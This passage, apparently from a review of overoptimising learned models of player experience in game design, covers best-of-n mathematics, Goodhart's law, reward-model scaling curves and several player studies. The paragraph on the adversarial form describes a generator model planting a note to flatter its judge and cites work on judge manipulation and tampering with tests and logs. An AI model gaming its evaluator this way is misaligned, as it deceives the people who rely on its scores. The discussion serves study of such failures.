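| n | Chance of a good level | Chance of a broken level | Expected quality | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 86% | 8% | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 13% | 87% | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Quality peaks at n = 4. From n = 19 onwards, the chosen level is on average worse than one picked at random, even though the expected score keeps rising.

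This model looks excellent on ordinary levels. If the studio draws two levels of different kinds at random, the model ranks them correctly 92% of the time, and its scores correlate with quality at 0.88. It gets a pair wrong only when one of the levels is broken, and a random set of forty levels has a 45% chance of containing no broken ones.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why accuracy can miss this. Rank everything the generator makes by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average quality at rank u. The expected quality of the best of n is then

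V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

In Gans's example, Q is 0.6 up to rank 0.49, 0.9 from there to 0.98, and 0.4 above that. As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the top of the ranking. At n = 64, half of the chosen levels come from about the top 1%, and at n = 1,000, half come from the top 0.07%. Pairwise accuracy averages over the whole ranking, so it is mostly determined by levels the search will almost never choose.

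### How high scores come to mislead

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues use these to interpret their results on reward models, and all four have equivalents in games.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the optimiser selects partly for noise in the model's predictions. Suppose the players who tried levels with blue backgrounds happened to be in a good mood, and the model learned a small bonus for blue. The generator will then make more blue levels. This wastes some of the search, but if quality and noise are both normal and independent, it can't make the chosen levels worse on average.

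The extremal form occurs when the search leaves the range of the training data, as it did with the corridor of four hundred coins. *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (2021) describes the same problem in a digital card game, where an evolutionary search uses a model's predictions of deck performance to find a varied set of strong decks. A model trained only on data collected beforehand would lead the search to decks with high predicted performance that lose when played. Evolutionary search is more prone to this problem than best-of-n because it keeps altering its best levels and so reaches content that random sampling would almost never produce.

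In the causal form, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. The coins are an example of this too, since players liked the routes the coins lay along. A related problem occurs when the model leaves out a quality that matters. All forty hand-made levels let players see where they were about to land, so the model could fit the data without learning that this matters. A generator will then hide platforms behind scenery if doing so raises the score even slightly.

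Rare high-scoring errors can occur even when every feature is within its usual range. Suppose one random level in ten thousand has its exit on top of its starting point. The player finishes at once without dying, so a frustration model trained on gameplay predicts almost no frustration. A studio choosing from ten levels will probably never see such a level, but an evolutionary search for low frustration will copy any it finds.

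In the adversarial form, the generator deliberately exploits its judge, which requires it to be able to represent that judge. For example, a language model that writes levels for another language model to rate might add a note to the level file saying that earlier testers loved the level. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak for such strategies. By 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang, Tian and colleagues, listed manipulation of the judge as an established category, along with tampering with the tests and logs the judge relies on.

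### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from Gao and colleagues, who wanted to know how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before quality falls. Measuring quality at every step would have taken too many human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard". This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised answers against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

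They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is zero when the optimised system gives every output the same probability as the original did, and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-n they used the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. This gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted two curves:

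- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α is roughly how fast quality rises at first, and β is how strongly the decline sets in. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400, and the whole gain is gone only at d = 5, or n of about 200 billion. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

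Larger proxy reward models and more training data both gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. If that holds in general, a studio can use accuracy on held-out data to help judge how hard it can optimise against a model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. Many game studies have only a few hundred comparisons, but they fit small models to a handful of features, so the threshold doesn't apply to them directly.

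Independent normal noise never makes quality fall, so it could not have produced these declines. Gao and colleagues attribute them mainly to the extremal form, as the answers moved away from those in the training data.

The "true" reward came from a "gold" language model of the same family as the proxies, so the experiment measured how far answers can be optimised against one model before their scores from another fall. The curves therefore do not show when people would have started to dislike the answers. If the gold model overvalued long answers, longer answers counted as better. Gao and colleagues name the use of a model in place of human judgement as their main limitation, because a mismatch between the labels and what people want is a second source of overoptimisation.

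*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these results, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse, so a bias towards long answers doesn't fully explain it.

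### When a decline occurs and when it does not

Optimising an inaccurate model does not always lead to overoptimisation. A model that scores every level too high by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n keeps picking better levels as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues identify four possible patterns as search increases: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

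They state that the curve turns at most once for any bounded measure of true quality, but this claim is too broad. Gui and colleagues show that the best-of-n curve turns no more often than true quality, Q, does as the score rises. If quality never falls as the score rises, best-of-n never gets worse as n increases. If quality rises and falls several times, the best-of-n curve can also turn several times, and a studio that stops increasing n at the first decline may miss a later improvement.

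Gui and colleagues also work out how the distribution of the errors determines the result. Suppose half of levels have quality 1 and half have quality 0, and the score is the quality plus a random error. The table gives the odds that a level with a given score is good, for three error distributions. As errors get larger, their probability falls fastest under the normal distribution, more slowly under the Laplace distribution, and most slowly under the heavy-tailed distribution (here Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

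| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 33 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 13,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

If the model's errors are normally distributed, a very high score is overwhelming evidence that a level is good, so further search keeps finding better levels. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger as scores rise, and the quality of the selected level stops improving. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score mostly indicates an extreme error, so the quality of the selected level eventually falls back to that of one picked at random.

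The result is worse when the errors are larger for bad levels. If the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for good levels and 2 for bad ones, a level that scores 4 is about six times as likely to be bad as good. Best-of-n can then do worse than a random pick. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, quality declined even though the scores ordered 83% of pairs correctly. Larger errors for bad levels seem plausible in games, because a model trained on forty decent levels has learned little about the ways a level can go wrong.

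Real reward models did better than these possibilities might suggest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, using 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. In one of these, quality clearly peaked at n = 2 and then fell. In three others, it fell from n = 1.

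Pairwise accuracy also predicted when limiting n would improve results on held-out questions. Given one case where a limit helped and one where it didn't clearly help, pairwise accuracy identified the case where it helped 97% of the time, and a measure based on the highest-scoring answers did so 98% of the time. A model can be accurate overall and wrong about the items it scores highest, as in Gans's example, but in these data low overall accuracy and errors at the top mostly occurred together. This is reassuring only for n up to 32 and for questions with right answers, whereas a game studio may search through thousands of levels for a quality on which people disagree.

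The amount of training data sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that in a simplified setting the gain from M comparisons and a KL limit of K is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Once K is well above log(pM), more search adds little improvement, and they recommend raising the limit in step with log(pM). The achievable gain therefore grows slowly with more data. When the amount of data is the constraint, going from 200 comparisons to 40,000 raises the gain by only about 40%.

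The proof assumes that comparing some items gives no information about the rest, whereas a studio's model is useful because it generalises to new levels. But the pattern also appeared in experiments with reward models that do generalise, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain at each size closely followed the square root of log M, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest models. As in the 2022 study, a larger reward model supplied the "true" quality. The researchers also used it to find the best n for each model, so achieving these gains depends on knowing when to stop.

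### Limits, stopping rules, ensembles and fresh labels

A studio can limit how far the generator moves from familiar content, for example by allowing no more than thirty coins. This rules out the corridor with four hundred coins, but not a bad combination of ordinary features. Such limits also restrict improvement. Under a KL limit of 0.19, about the divergence produced by choosing the better of two samples, Aouad and colleagues' bound allows a gain of at most 0.62 standard deviations.

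The distance that optimisation moves the output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, is a poor guide to risk. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the model wrongly scores the second as 1. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 reduces the average error from 0.33 to 0.15, even though the KL divergence is fairly large at 0.28. A much smaller change, to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, has a KL divergence of only 0.013 but raises the average error to 0.40. Wahi also shows that if the model's errors span a range of width M, a KL divergence of d can increase the average error by at most M√(d/2). For best-of-two with M = 1, this limit is 0.31, which is too loose to be of much use.

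*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a possible real case, in which researchers trained a model for legal reasoning. Between two early checkpoints, its score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL at the second checkpoint was only 0.007, but software for this type of training often logs KL per token (a word or part of a word), so the KL for a whole answer may have been hundreds of times greater. A safe KL limit in one project may therefore be a poor guide for another. The limit also depends on the method of optimisation, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. In their experiments, a penalty on KL had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early.

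Early stopping works well if the studio knows when to stop. In Gans's example, stopping at n = 4 raises quality from 0.74 to 0.84, but the score is still rising at that point, so it doesn't show the studio when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, finds the best stopping point but needs measurements of true quality. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled answers to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. In the six failing combinations, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with n = 32. Choosing at random with a preference for higher scores, instead of always taking the highest, did about as well. Gui and colleagues warn that labelled data can't show what happens beyond the number of answers collected. Testing the best of 32 levels therefore doesn't show a studio how good the best of 1,000 would be.

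A studio using an ensemble trains several models and averages their scores, or marks a level down when the scores differ. Averaging reduces only the errors that the models make independently. For example, if half of each model's error variance is shared with the others, averaging five models leaves 60% of the variance, and averaging a thousand still leaves slightly more than half. Five models trained on the same forty levels will probably all give higher scores to levels with coins. Wahi makes the same point about panels of language-model judges, which can all favour long answers or familiar phrases, and adds that repeated optimisation against one panel can expose weaknesses the judges share.

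*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the score of unfamiliar outputs. It trains a second model to imitate the reward model's internal features on typical answers, takes poor imitation as a sign that an output is unfamiliar, and subtracts a penalty from its score. In its experiments, performance with standard best-of-n sampling rose and then fell, while performance with the penalty kept improving. A game studio using this method would risk penalising excellent levels because they are original. The penalty also doesn't correct errors about familiar outputs, such as a common kind of level that the reward model overrates.

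The most direct remedy is to collect new labels during the search. The studio runs the search for a while, has people play the top levels, adds their reports to the training data, and repeats. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) calls this online training, as opposed to offline training on data collected beforehand. According to the *Hearthstone* paper, this should work because the search finds decks that the model overrates, and their actual results then correct the model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that the same curve applies afresh in each round. Dividing the search into k rounds then adds βd log k to the final quality. This reduces the part of the problem that β describes but does not reduce the noise captured by α.

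*Hearthstone* decks are a convenient case because software can play the matches, whereas labels for fun must come from people, and each round needs new ones. The corrections also depend on which levels the players try. If the studio tests only the top fifty, it learns where the model overrates levels but not which good levels the model rejects. Wang and colleagues warn that when a generator and its judge adapt to each other over many rounds, they can end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them. New labels also don't correct biases in the players' reports, such as the extra weight people give to endings when they recall an experience.

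## Optimised games that people then played

Researchers who optimise a game often stop once its score has gone up. *Searching for Balanced 2D Brawler Games* (Shields, Mawhorter and colleagues, 2022) points out that studies of automatic game balancing often end without asking players whether the results feel balanced. A few groups have given people the optimised games to play. Their studies are small, and most optimised something simpler than a learned model of fun, but they test directly whether a higher score means a better game.

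### Adjusting a game while a child plays it

Bug-Smasher, the floor-tile game from the comparison of ratings and choices, is one of the few cases where researchers carried out every step, from collecting players' reports to testing on new players. A child stands on a square of 36 tiles, and coloured lights (the bugs) appear on one tile after another. She smashes a bug by stepping on its tile before the light goes out. In *Real-time Game Adaptation for Optimizing Player Satisfaction*, Yannakakis and Hallam (2009) could change how fast the bugs came and went and how unpredictably they moved around the floor. Following Malone, they called the speed "challenge" and the unpredictability "curiosity". Each had a low, an average and a high level, giving nine versions of the game.

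To train the model, 72 children aged eight to ten played versions of the game for ninety seconds each and said which of two had been more fun. Equipment failures reduced the 144 comparisons to 137. The model was a neural network with four inputs: the child's average response time, how often the child pressed the tiles, how much the pressure of their steps varied, and how unpredictable the bugs were. Its accuracy over three folds was 70%, 73.33% and 90%, an average of 77.77%. Yannakakis and Hallam used the network from the 90% fold to control the game, but the average is a better estimate of its accuracy, as with the best folds for *The Division*.

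The networks were trained on whole games, but a game that adapts during play needs a score from them before it ends. The researchers recalculated the inputs on shorter stretches of play and checked whether the networks still picked the game that the child had preferred. Accuracy fell to 62.23% when they cut each game in half, and to about 58% for much shorter pieces. Windows of 45 seconds, with a new one starting every 15 seconds, gave the highest accuracy, at 64.53%.

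That lower figure describes the model as the game used it, and even that is probably an overestimate. The researchers tested all three networks on all 137 pairs, including those each network was trained on. They also had to assume that a child's verdict on the whole game held for every part of it, which they call "rather dubious".

This schedule allowed the game to change after 45, 60 and 75 seconds. At each of these moments a program calculated how much the model's score y would change if one of the inputs rose slightly. For the unpredictability H, this gradient is

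∂y/∂H = y(1 − y) × Σ oᵢ(1 − oᵢ)aᵢbᵢ

The sum is over the network's hidden neurons. For neuron i, oᵢ is its output, aᵢ is the weight from H to the neuron, and bᵢ is the weight from the neuron to the score. The program raised unpredictability by one level if the gradient was above 0.1, lowered it by one level if the gradient was below −0.1, and otherwise moved it up or down at random.

Speed is not an input to the model, but it affects how often a child presses the tiles and how quickly she responds, so the program used an indirect rule to set it. The program raised the speed if the score would improve with more presses and quicker responses, lowered it if the score would improve with fewer presses and slower responses, and otherwise left it unchanged.

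Yannakakis and Hallam acknowledge that moving a whole level can overshoot, because the gradient gives a direction but no distance. The factor y(1 − y) is another weakness of the formula. When the score is 0.5, this factor is 0.25, and the sum has to exceed 0.4 for the gradient to pass the threshold. When the score is 0.05, the sum has to exceed 2.1. The program is therefore most likely to choose at random when the model's score for the game is very low. The researchers found that the score often dropped very low after a wrong adjustment and did not easily recover before the game ended, and these random choices may be part of the reason.

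### Which version the children preferred

For the test, 24 new children each played two games that adapted and two that stayed at the average level of speed and unpredictability. The order varied from child to child. After the second, third and fourth games, each child compared the latest game with the one before it. Fifty of the 72 comparisons were between an adaptive game and a static one. The children found the adaptive game more fun in 18, the static game more fun in 12, and both equally fun in 20; they never chose "neither was fun".

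If the children had no real preference, each of the 30 clear answers would be like the toss of a coin. The chance of 18 or more for the adaptive game would be

P = [C(30,18) + C(30,19) + … + C(30,30)] / 2³⁰ = 194,129,627 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.18

where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 30. The published figure is 0.1002, which is what the sum gives if it starts at 19 and so leaves out the result that actually occurred. Neither value is significant by the usual standard of 0.05. Even 0.18 is a little too favourable, because some children supplied two or three of the comparisons and their answers are not independent.

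The researchers also report that in 76% of comparisons the children liked the adaptive game at least as much as the static one. They give a probability of 0.000159 for this result occurring by chance, which assumes that chance would produce 50%. But 40% of the answers were ties, which count as successes here, so chance would produce about 70% if the other answers split evenly. By the same count, the children liked the static game at least as much as the adaptive one in 64% of comparisons.

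The result was much clearer in the model's own scores. Its score for the adaptive game differed from its score for the static one by at least 0.05 in 37 of the 50 pairs, and was higher in 28 of those 37 (p = 0.0012). This shows that the program could raise the score it was built to raise. Yannakakis and Hallam take it as showing that adaptation improved the children's experience, but the children's own answers are inconclusive on whether they had more fun, since the 95% interval around 18 out of 30 runs from about 42% to 75%.

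The model's score can change a lot when the game hardly changes. For one boy, it gave the static game 0.06 and the adaptive game 0.73. According to the list of adjustments, the adaptive game's predictability fell one level at 45 seconds, returned to average at 60 and rose one level at 75, so the game differed from the static one for only 30 of its 90 seconds. But most of the model's inputs describe the player, and he pressed the tiles 42 times in the adaptive game and 60 times in the static one. He played the adaptive game first, so he may have pressed less often because he was still getting used to the floor. The model was right that he preferred the adaptive game, though perhaps not because of anything the program did.

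Yannakakis and Hallam try to rule out this kind of drift by showing that the scores of a child's two static games did not differ significantly on average. But the average difference would also be near zero if scores swung widely in both directions.

The study's design limited how much the adaptive game could differ from the other version. The two were identical for the first 45 seconds, and the last adjustment could affect only the final 15. That may be why so many children could not choose between them.

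### Whether wrong adjustments explain the result

Yannakakis and Hallam suggest that the children who preferred the static game had mostly received wrong adjustments. They call an adjustment wrong if the model's score was at least 0.05 lower 15 seconds later. Of 150 adjustments, 28 were wrong, 57 raised the score, and the other 65 made no clear difference. Nearly all the wrong ones involved unpredictability rather than speed. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages the researchers report.

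| Child's answer | Comparisons | Adaptive games with a wrong adjustment | Of those, games that the model scored below the static one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive more fun | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Equally fun | 20 | 7 | 1 |
| Static more fun | 12 | 10 | 4 |

Wrong adjustments were more common in the games that children liked less. Among the 30 clear answers, the correlation is 0.49 (p = 0.0059), and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives p of about 0.01. When all games with a wrong adjustment are excluded, the children preferred the adaptive version by 12 to 2.

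An adjustment is defined as "wrong" entirely by what the model's score did next, and that score depends largely on how the child was playing. A child who was getting tired or bored would press fewer tiles whatever the program did, so the model's score might fall, and she might then say that the game was less fun, even if the adjustment had no effect. The results therefore don't establish that adaptation works when it goes right. Separating these explanations would require knowing how often the score falls over the same 15 seconds in the static games, which have no adjustments, and the researchers do not report this.

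The last column of the table is even harder to reconcile with their explanation. If wrong adjustments had spoiled the game in a way that the model could detect, the model should have scored those games below the static ones. Children liked ten of the games with a wrong adjustment less than the static game, but the model scored six of those ten at least as high as the static game. So in at least half of the 12 cases where a child preferred the static game, the model's score did not favour it.

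The analysis also counts some games twice, treating their appearances in two comparisons as separate. The 24 children played two adaptive games each, so there were only 48 adaptive games and at most 144 adjustments. A better control would have been a version that changed levels at random at the same three moments. If children had liked that version as much as the adaptive one, the benefit would have come from variety rather than the model.

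### A second model, based on heart signals

The children's heart signals provide a partial check, because the program did not use them. In *Game Adaptivity Impact on Affective Physical Interaction*, Yannakakis scored the same 30 clear comparisons with a different network, which he and Hallam had trained earlier on heart data and reports of fun from 72 children. Its inputs were average heart rate, the variation in the time between beats, and the strength of the fast fluctuations in heart rate, which mental or emotional stress suppresses. Its training accuracy averaged 79.76%, and he again used the network from the best fold (89.29%).

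This second network agreed with the children in 22 of the 30 pairs. Chance would do that well less than 1% of the time, so the network had learned something that carried over to new children and to a game that changed as they played. But it scored the adaptive game higher in only 14 of the 30 pairs. The model that the program was optimising had scored the adaptive game higher in three-quarters of the pairs with a clear difference, although that count also included pairs that the children had called equal. If much of the improvement came from the first model's error, we would expect the score to rise on that model and stay flat on an independent one.

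Yannakakis divides the pairs into two clusters. In 17 pairs, the child's heart beat faster in the adaptive game, and 12 of the answers favoured that game. In the other 13, the heart beat more slowly and less evenly in the adaptive game, and six answers favoured it while seven favoured the static game. (Yannakakis reports six for the static game, but his totals of 18 adaptive and 12 static require seven.) The difference between the clusters could easily be chance, with a one-sided probability of about 0.16. The children in the first cluster may also simply have been moving more.

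### Games optimised for balance

Two other groups optimised for balance, meaning that both players have a fair chance. Both groups computed their measures from matches between software agents, rather than from a learned model of players' reports, and then asked people what they noticed.

*It might be balanced, but is it actually good?* (Rupp, Puddu and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that rearranges the map of a small survival game. Two players compete on a six-by-six grid of tiles and win by collecting five pieces of food or outliving the opponent. Rupp and colleagues had trained the program with reinforcement learning to swap tiles until two identical agents win equally often. A balance of 0.5 means equal wins, and 0 or 1 means one agent always wins.

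Each of 71 people played two versions of a map randomly assigned from a set of four, one from before the changes and one from after, in random order and without knowing which was which. They answered six questions about each version: how easy it was to move around, how much food was near the starting point and how much water was near it, first for themselves and then for their opponent. The middle of each five-point scale meant the right amount.

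| Map | Simulated balance | People | Answers that changed significantly, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.0 to 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 23 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0.0 | 12 | 0 |

People noticed some of the changes. On the second map, the median answer about their own movement went from −2, the worst score, to 0. On the first map, swapping a single water tile moved the median for their own water from −1.5 to 0. Of the nine statistically significant changes, four were improvements that moved the median closer to the middle, two moved it further away, and three left it where it was. The researchers ran 24 tests without correcting for their number, arguing that a correction would hide real effects in such small groups. With the standard but strict Bonferroni correction, only two of the nine changes would remain significant, both on the second map.

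Map 4 starts from the balanced version of map 2, so two groups rated the same level, which gives an unplanned check on the answers. The 20 people who played it as part of map 2 gave a median of 1 for the food near them, meaning slightly too much, while the 12 who played it as part of map 4 gave a median of −1, meaning slightly too little. The first group had compared the level with a version that offered them very little food, so their answers may reflect the contrast between the two levels more than either level itself. The researchers also converted the comparisons into absolute scores by adding the two answers and cutting off anything beyond the ends of the scale, which could add some distortion.

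Rupp and colleagues conclude that their method improves perceived balance in most cases. They did not ask players whether the game was fun, or even whether it felt fair overall.

The participants played against a greedy program that always went for the nearest food, but the balance measure came from matches between two copies of that kind of agent. A map on which identical agents win equally often may not be fair when one player is a person who learns from one match to the next.

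Shields and colleagues searched a much larger space. They generated brawlers, in which two characters try to knock each other off a platform. Their program set 24 values, such as jump force and damage, for each character and its single attack, and placed up to ten platforms. A simple agent played each candidate against itself. The fitness score rewarded hits, damage and matches of about 45 seconds, and penalised matches in which one side did much better. An evolutionary search ran for 98 to 315 generations of 100 games each. The researchers took one high-scoring game from each of three runs, and three random games for comparison.

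Twenty-four people played all six games in pairs. The researchers recalculated the fitness from these human matches, leaving out the terms for time because people play more slowly and stop to joke or experiment. The evolved games averaged about 100 and the random ones about 16, so the evolved games still scored higher when people played them instead of software.

The players' ratings differed much less between the evolved and random games. Of seven qualities, including balance, enjoyment and immersion, only ease of control differed significantly between the two groups (p < 0.017), and that difference would not be significant after correcting for seven tests. Balance ratings did vary between individual games. Players found one evolved game, C, especially balanced, but they said the same of F, a random game that was extremely hard to control. With three games in each group, the study could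 have missed a real difference in enjoyment. Still, a clear difference might be expected, because random games are a low baseline and the search had enormously raised the score it was optimising.

This failure is different from the one in Bug-Smasher's heart data. The fitness score predicted the events of human matches reasonably well, so the agents were not the main problem. Those events were less closely related to how people experienced the matches than the researchers had expected. For example, equal damage on both sides may not feel fair to someone whose character keeps sliding off the platform.

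Narrower targets seem to transfer better to human players. Shields and colleagues report that Isaksen and colleagues optimised a one-button game for a chosen difficulty, using an agent that makes human-like mistakes, and that people's judgements of difficulty broadly matched the agent's. According to Rupp and colleagues, Rogers and colleagues generated game economies of low or high complexity, and players perceived the difference as intended. Difficulty and complexity are closer to things a program can count, and neither result establishes that players enjoyed the games more.

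### Evolved board games

The best-known success is the board game Yavalath, which Cameron Browne's program Ludi evolved in 2007 by recombining the rules of existing games. It went on sale two years later. Browne's *Evolutionary Game Design* explains that Ludi stores each game as a tree of rules, so it can swap a branch of one game (how to win, say) with a branch of another. Software agents then play the new game against each other. Ludi discards games with serious flaws and scores the rest on criteria that Browne had already compared with human players' scores. Its score is therefore closer to an experience model than the fitness of the brawlers, which no one had checked against players beforehand.

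The filter rejected nearly all of the evolved games. Browne's slides for *Evolutionary Game Design* list 79 source games and 1,389 valid offspring, of which only 19, or about 1.4%, were playable. Human testers then ranked the evolved games. Ludi and the testers both put Ndengrod first, which would happen by chance about one time in nineteen. Nathan (2018) recounts in *Cameron Browne’s “Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games”* that Yavalath was the testers' second favourite.

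In Yavalath, a player wins by getting four pieces in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. If White has pieces on the first, second and fourth cells of a line, Black has to take the third cell to stop White from winning, and loses if that move completes a line of three black pieces. *Yavalath*, a chapter of Browne's book, credits these forced moves with making the game interesting, though no one had written them into Ludi as a goal.

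By 2012, users of the website BoardGameGeek had ranked Yavalath 99th among more than 4,300 abstract games. Only seven of the more than 200 abstract games from 2007 ranked higher. This is stronger evidence of enjoyment than any of the laboratory studies provide, because people chose to buy the game and kept playing it, but weaker in other ways. Browne reported these figures when making the case for a prize. The publisher advertised that a computer had invented the game, which may have attracted sympathetic players, and the ratings have the same selection problem as other hobbyists' reviews.

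The ranking is also for a single game that people had picked from a shortlist, so it is weak evidence of how good Ludi's average output was, or of whether Ludi's scores ordered the other playable games correctly. This hardly matters to a publisher, because a search that yields two good games and seventeen forgettable ones is still worthwhile. A studio that wanted to release the highest-scoring game without anyone playing it first would need much more evidence.

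Browne and the publisher renamed Ndengrod Pentalath and moved it to Yavalath's hexagonal board so that they could sell the two games as a set. Players later found that it worked better on Ludi's original board, where the sharp corners allow more varied tactics.

### Letting players' behaviour choose the design

A search can also measure real players directly instead of using a model. *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem* (Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2016) does this with game designs. A bandit algorithm starts by giving different players different versions. As results come in, it sends more players to the versions that are doing well, and occasionally tries the others in case their early results were bad luck. If a thousand people play four versions, an ordinary experiment assigns 250 to each, while a bandit might assign 700 to the best and 100 to each of the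 rest.

Lomas and colleagues compared bandits with random assignment in two experiments. They found that bandits can make this kind of design work more efficient and leave fewer people with poor versions. They also concluded that people have to stay involved to make sure the system optimises the right metric.

That warning applies even though there is no learned model whose mistakes the search could exploit. If the metric is minutes played, a bandit will find the version that people play longest, and more data will only make that result more certain. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, the platform could not distinguish better content from a stronger impulse to continue, and a perfect bandit would not solve that problem. Bandits also need a steady supply of players for every version, so they are better suited to choosing between dozens of designs than to searching through thousands of new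 levels.

### Strength of the search and the question put to players

The four studies with reported human judgements differ in almost everything that might affect the result.

| Case | What the program could change | Amount of search | Question to players | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-Smasher | Two settings with three levels each | Three steps per game | Which game was more fun? | Average settings |
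| Survival maps | Positions of tiles on a 6 × 6 grid | Swaps until agents win equally often | How easy is movement, and how much food and water is there? | Original map |
| Brawlers | 24 values per character, plus platforms | 98 to 315 generations of 100 games | Seven ratings, including balance and enjoyment | Random games |
| Ludi | The rules of a board game | 1,389 valid games, 19 of them playable | How good is the game? | Other evolved games, then published ones |

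Bug-Smasher is the only one of these games whose players answered the same question used to train the model, but its search was the weakest. Children had already tried all nine combinations of settings during training, so the program could not find anything like the corridor with four hundred coins, although a game that changed partway through was new. Its disappointing result is therefore weak evidence about heavy optimisation. If scores are normally distributed, the model's accuracy of 64.53% implies a correlation of about 0.44, and choosing the best of three levels would gain less than 0.4 standard deviations. Over half of a ninety-second game, a child would struggle to notice an improvement of that size, and it would be even harder to confirm with 30 clear answers.

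The brawlers and Ludi's games both came out of long searches with simulated players, but people judged them very differently. One plausible reason is that Browne had compared his criteria with human scores before relying on them. Another is that a turn-based board game depends less on the feel of the controls, which a simulated player does not experience. The comparison is also unfair, because Shields and colleagues picked at random from their high-scoring games and reported on all three, whereas Yavalath is famous because it was one of the best. If they had evolved nineteen brawlers and published the players' favourite, their study might also look like a success.

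None of these researchers had people play games from short, longer and very long searches by the same program. Gao and colleagues could plot their curves because a second model supplied the "true" score at every step. No one has yet plotted such a curve for a game using players' reports as the score. That would have required asking children to compare versions of Bug-Smasher after one, two and three adjustments, or saving a few of the brawlers from the tenth and hundredth generations as well as the last.

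## Optimised games that only models have judged

Unlike Bug-Smasher and the brawlers, most optimised games are never tested with human players. *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk, 2024) reviewed 86 recent papers that each introduced a new level generator. Only 27 used human players in the evaluation, while 33 used a fitness score, which rates each level's quality with a single number. Both counts are generous because they include any use of a method, however limited.

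Some optimised games have been judged only by models, mainly because this takes little extra work. A search that needs thousands of scores has to get them from a program, and researchers can then use the same program to evaluate the finished levels.

An evaluation that relies only on a model's scores can show that the search works, but not that the experience improved. The first isn't trivial, since a search can get stuck, or the generator may be unable to build anything that scores better than a random level. If the score rises by 15 points, the reports people would give may have risen by 15, or they may have fallen by 5 while the model's error grew by 20. To tell these apart, researchers need reports from people, or at least a second measure that doesn't share the model's errors.

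### Racetracks built to raise arousal

Barthet, Branco and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, generated tracks for *Solid Rally*, a driving game from the AGAIN dataset. More than 100 people had raced against three computer-controlled cars around a circuit and then traced their own arousal while watching the recording. The new tracks were meant to make arousal follow a chosen pattern, such as rising throughout the race.

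The researchers cut each session into three-second windows and described each window by 29 features, including speed, score and distance to the other cars. They labelled each pair of consecutive windows 1 if arousal rose from the first to the second and 0 if it fell, and left out very small changes. To predict the label of a new pair, the model finds the most similar pairs in the data and averages their labels, giving closer matches more weight. Suppose the three nearest matches are at distances 1, 2 and 4, with labels 1, 1 and 0. If the weights are 1 divided by the distance, the prediction is 1.5/1.75, or 0.86, which counts as a rise because it is above 0.5.

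The model can't score a generated track until something drives on it, so Barthet and colleagues used a simple agent that steers towards the next checkpoint and always accelerates. The agent drives three laps while the model predicts a change in arousal every three seconds. The reward is the negative of the area between the predicted trace and the target trace, so a perfect match gives a reward of zero.

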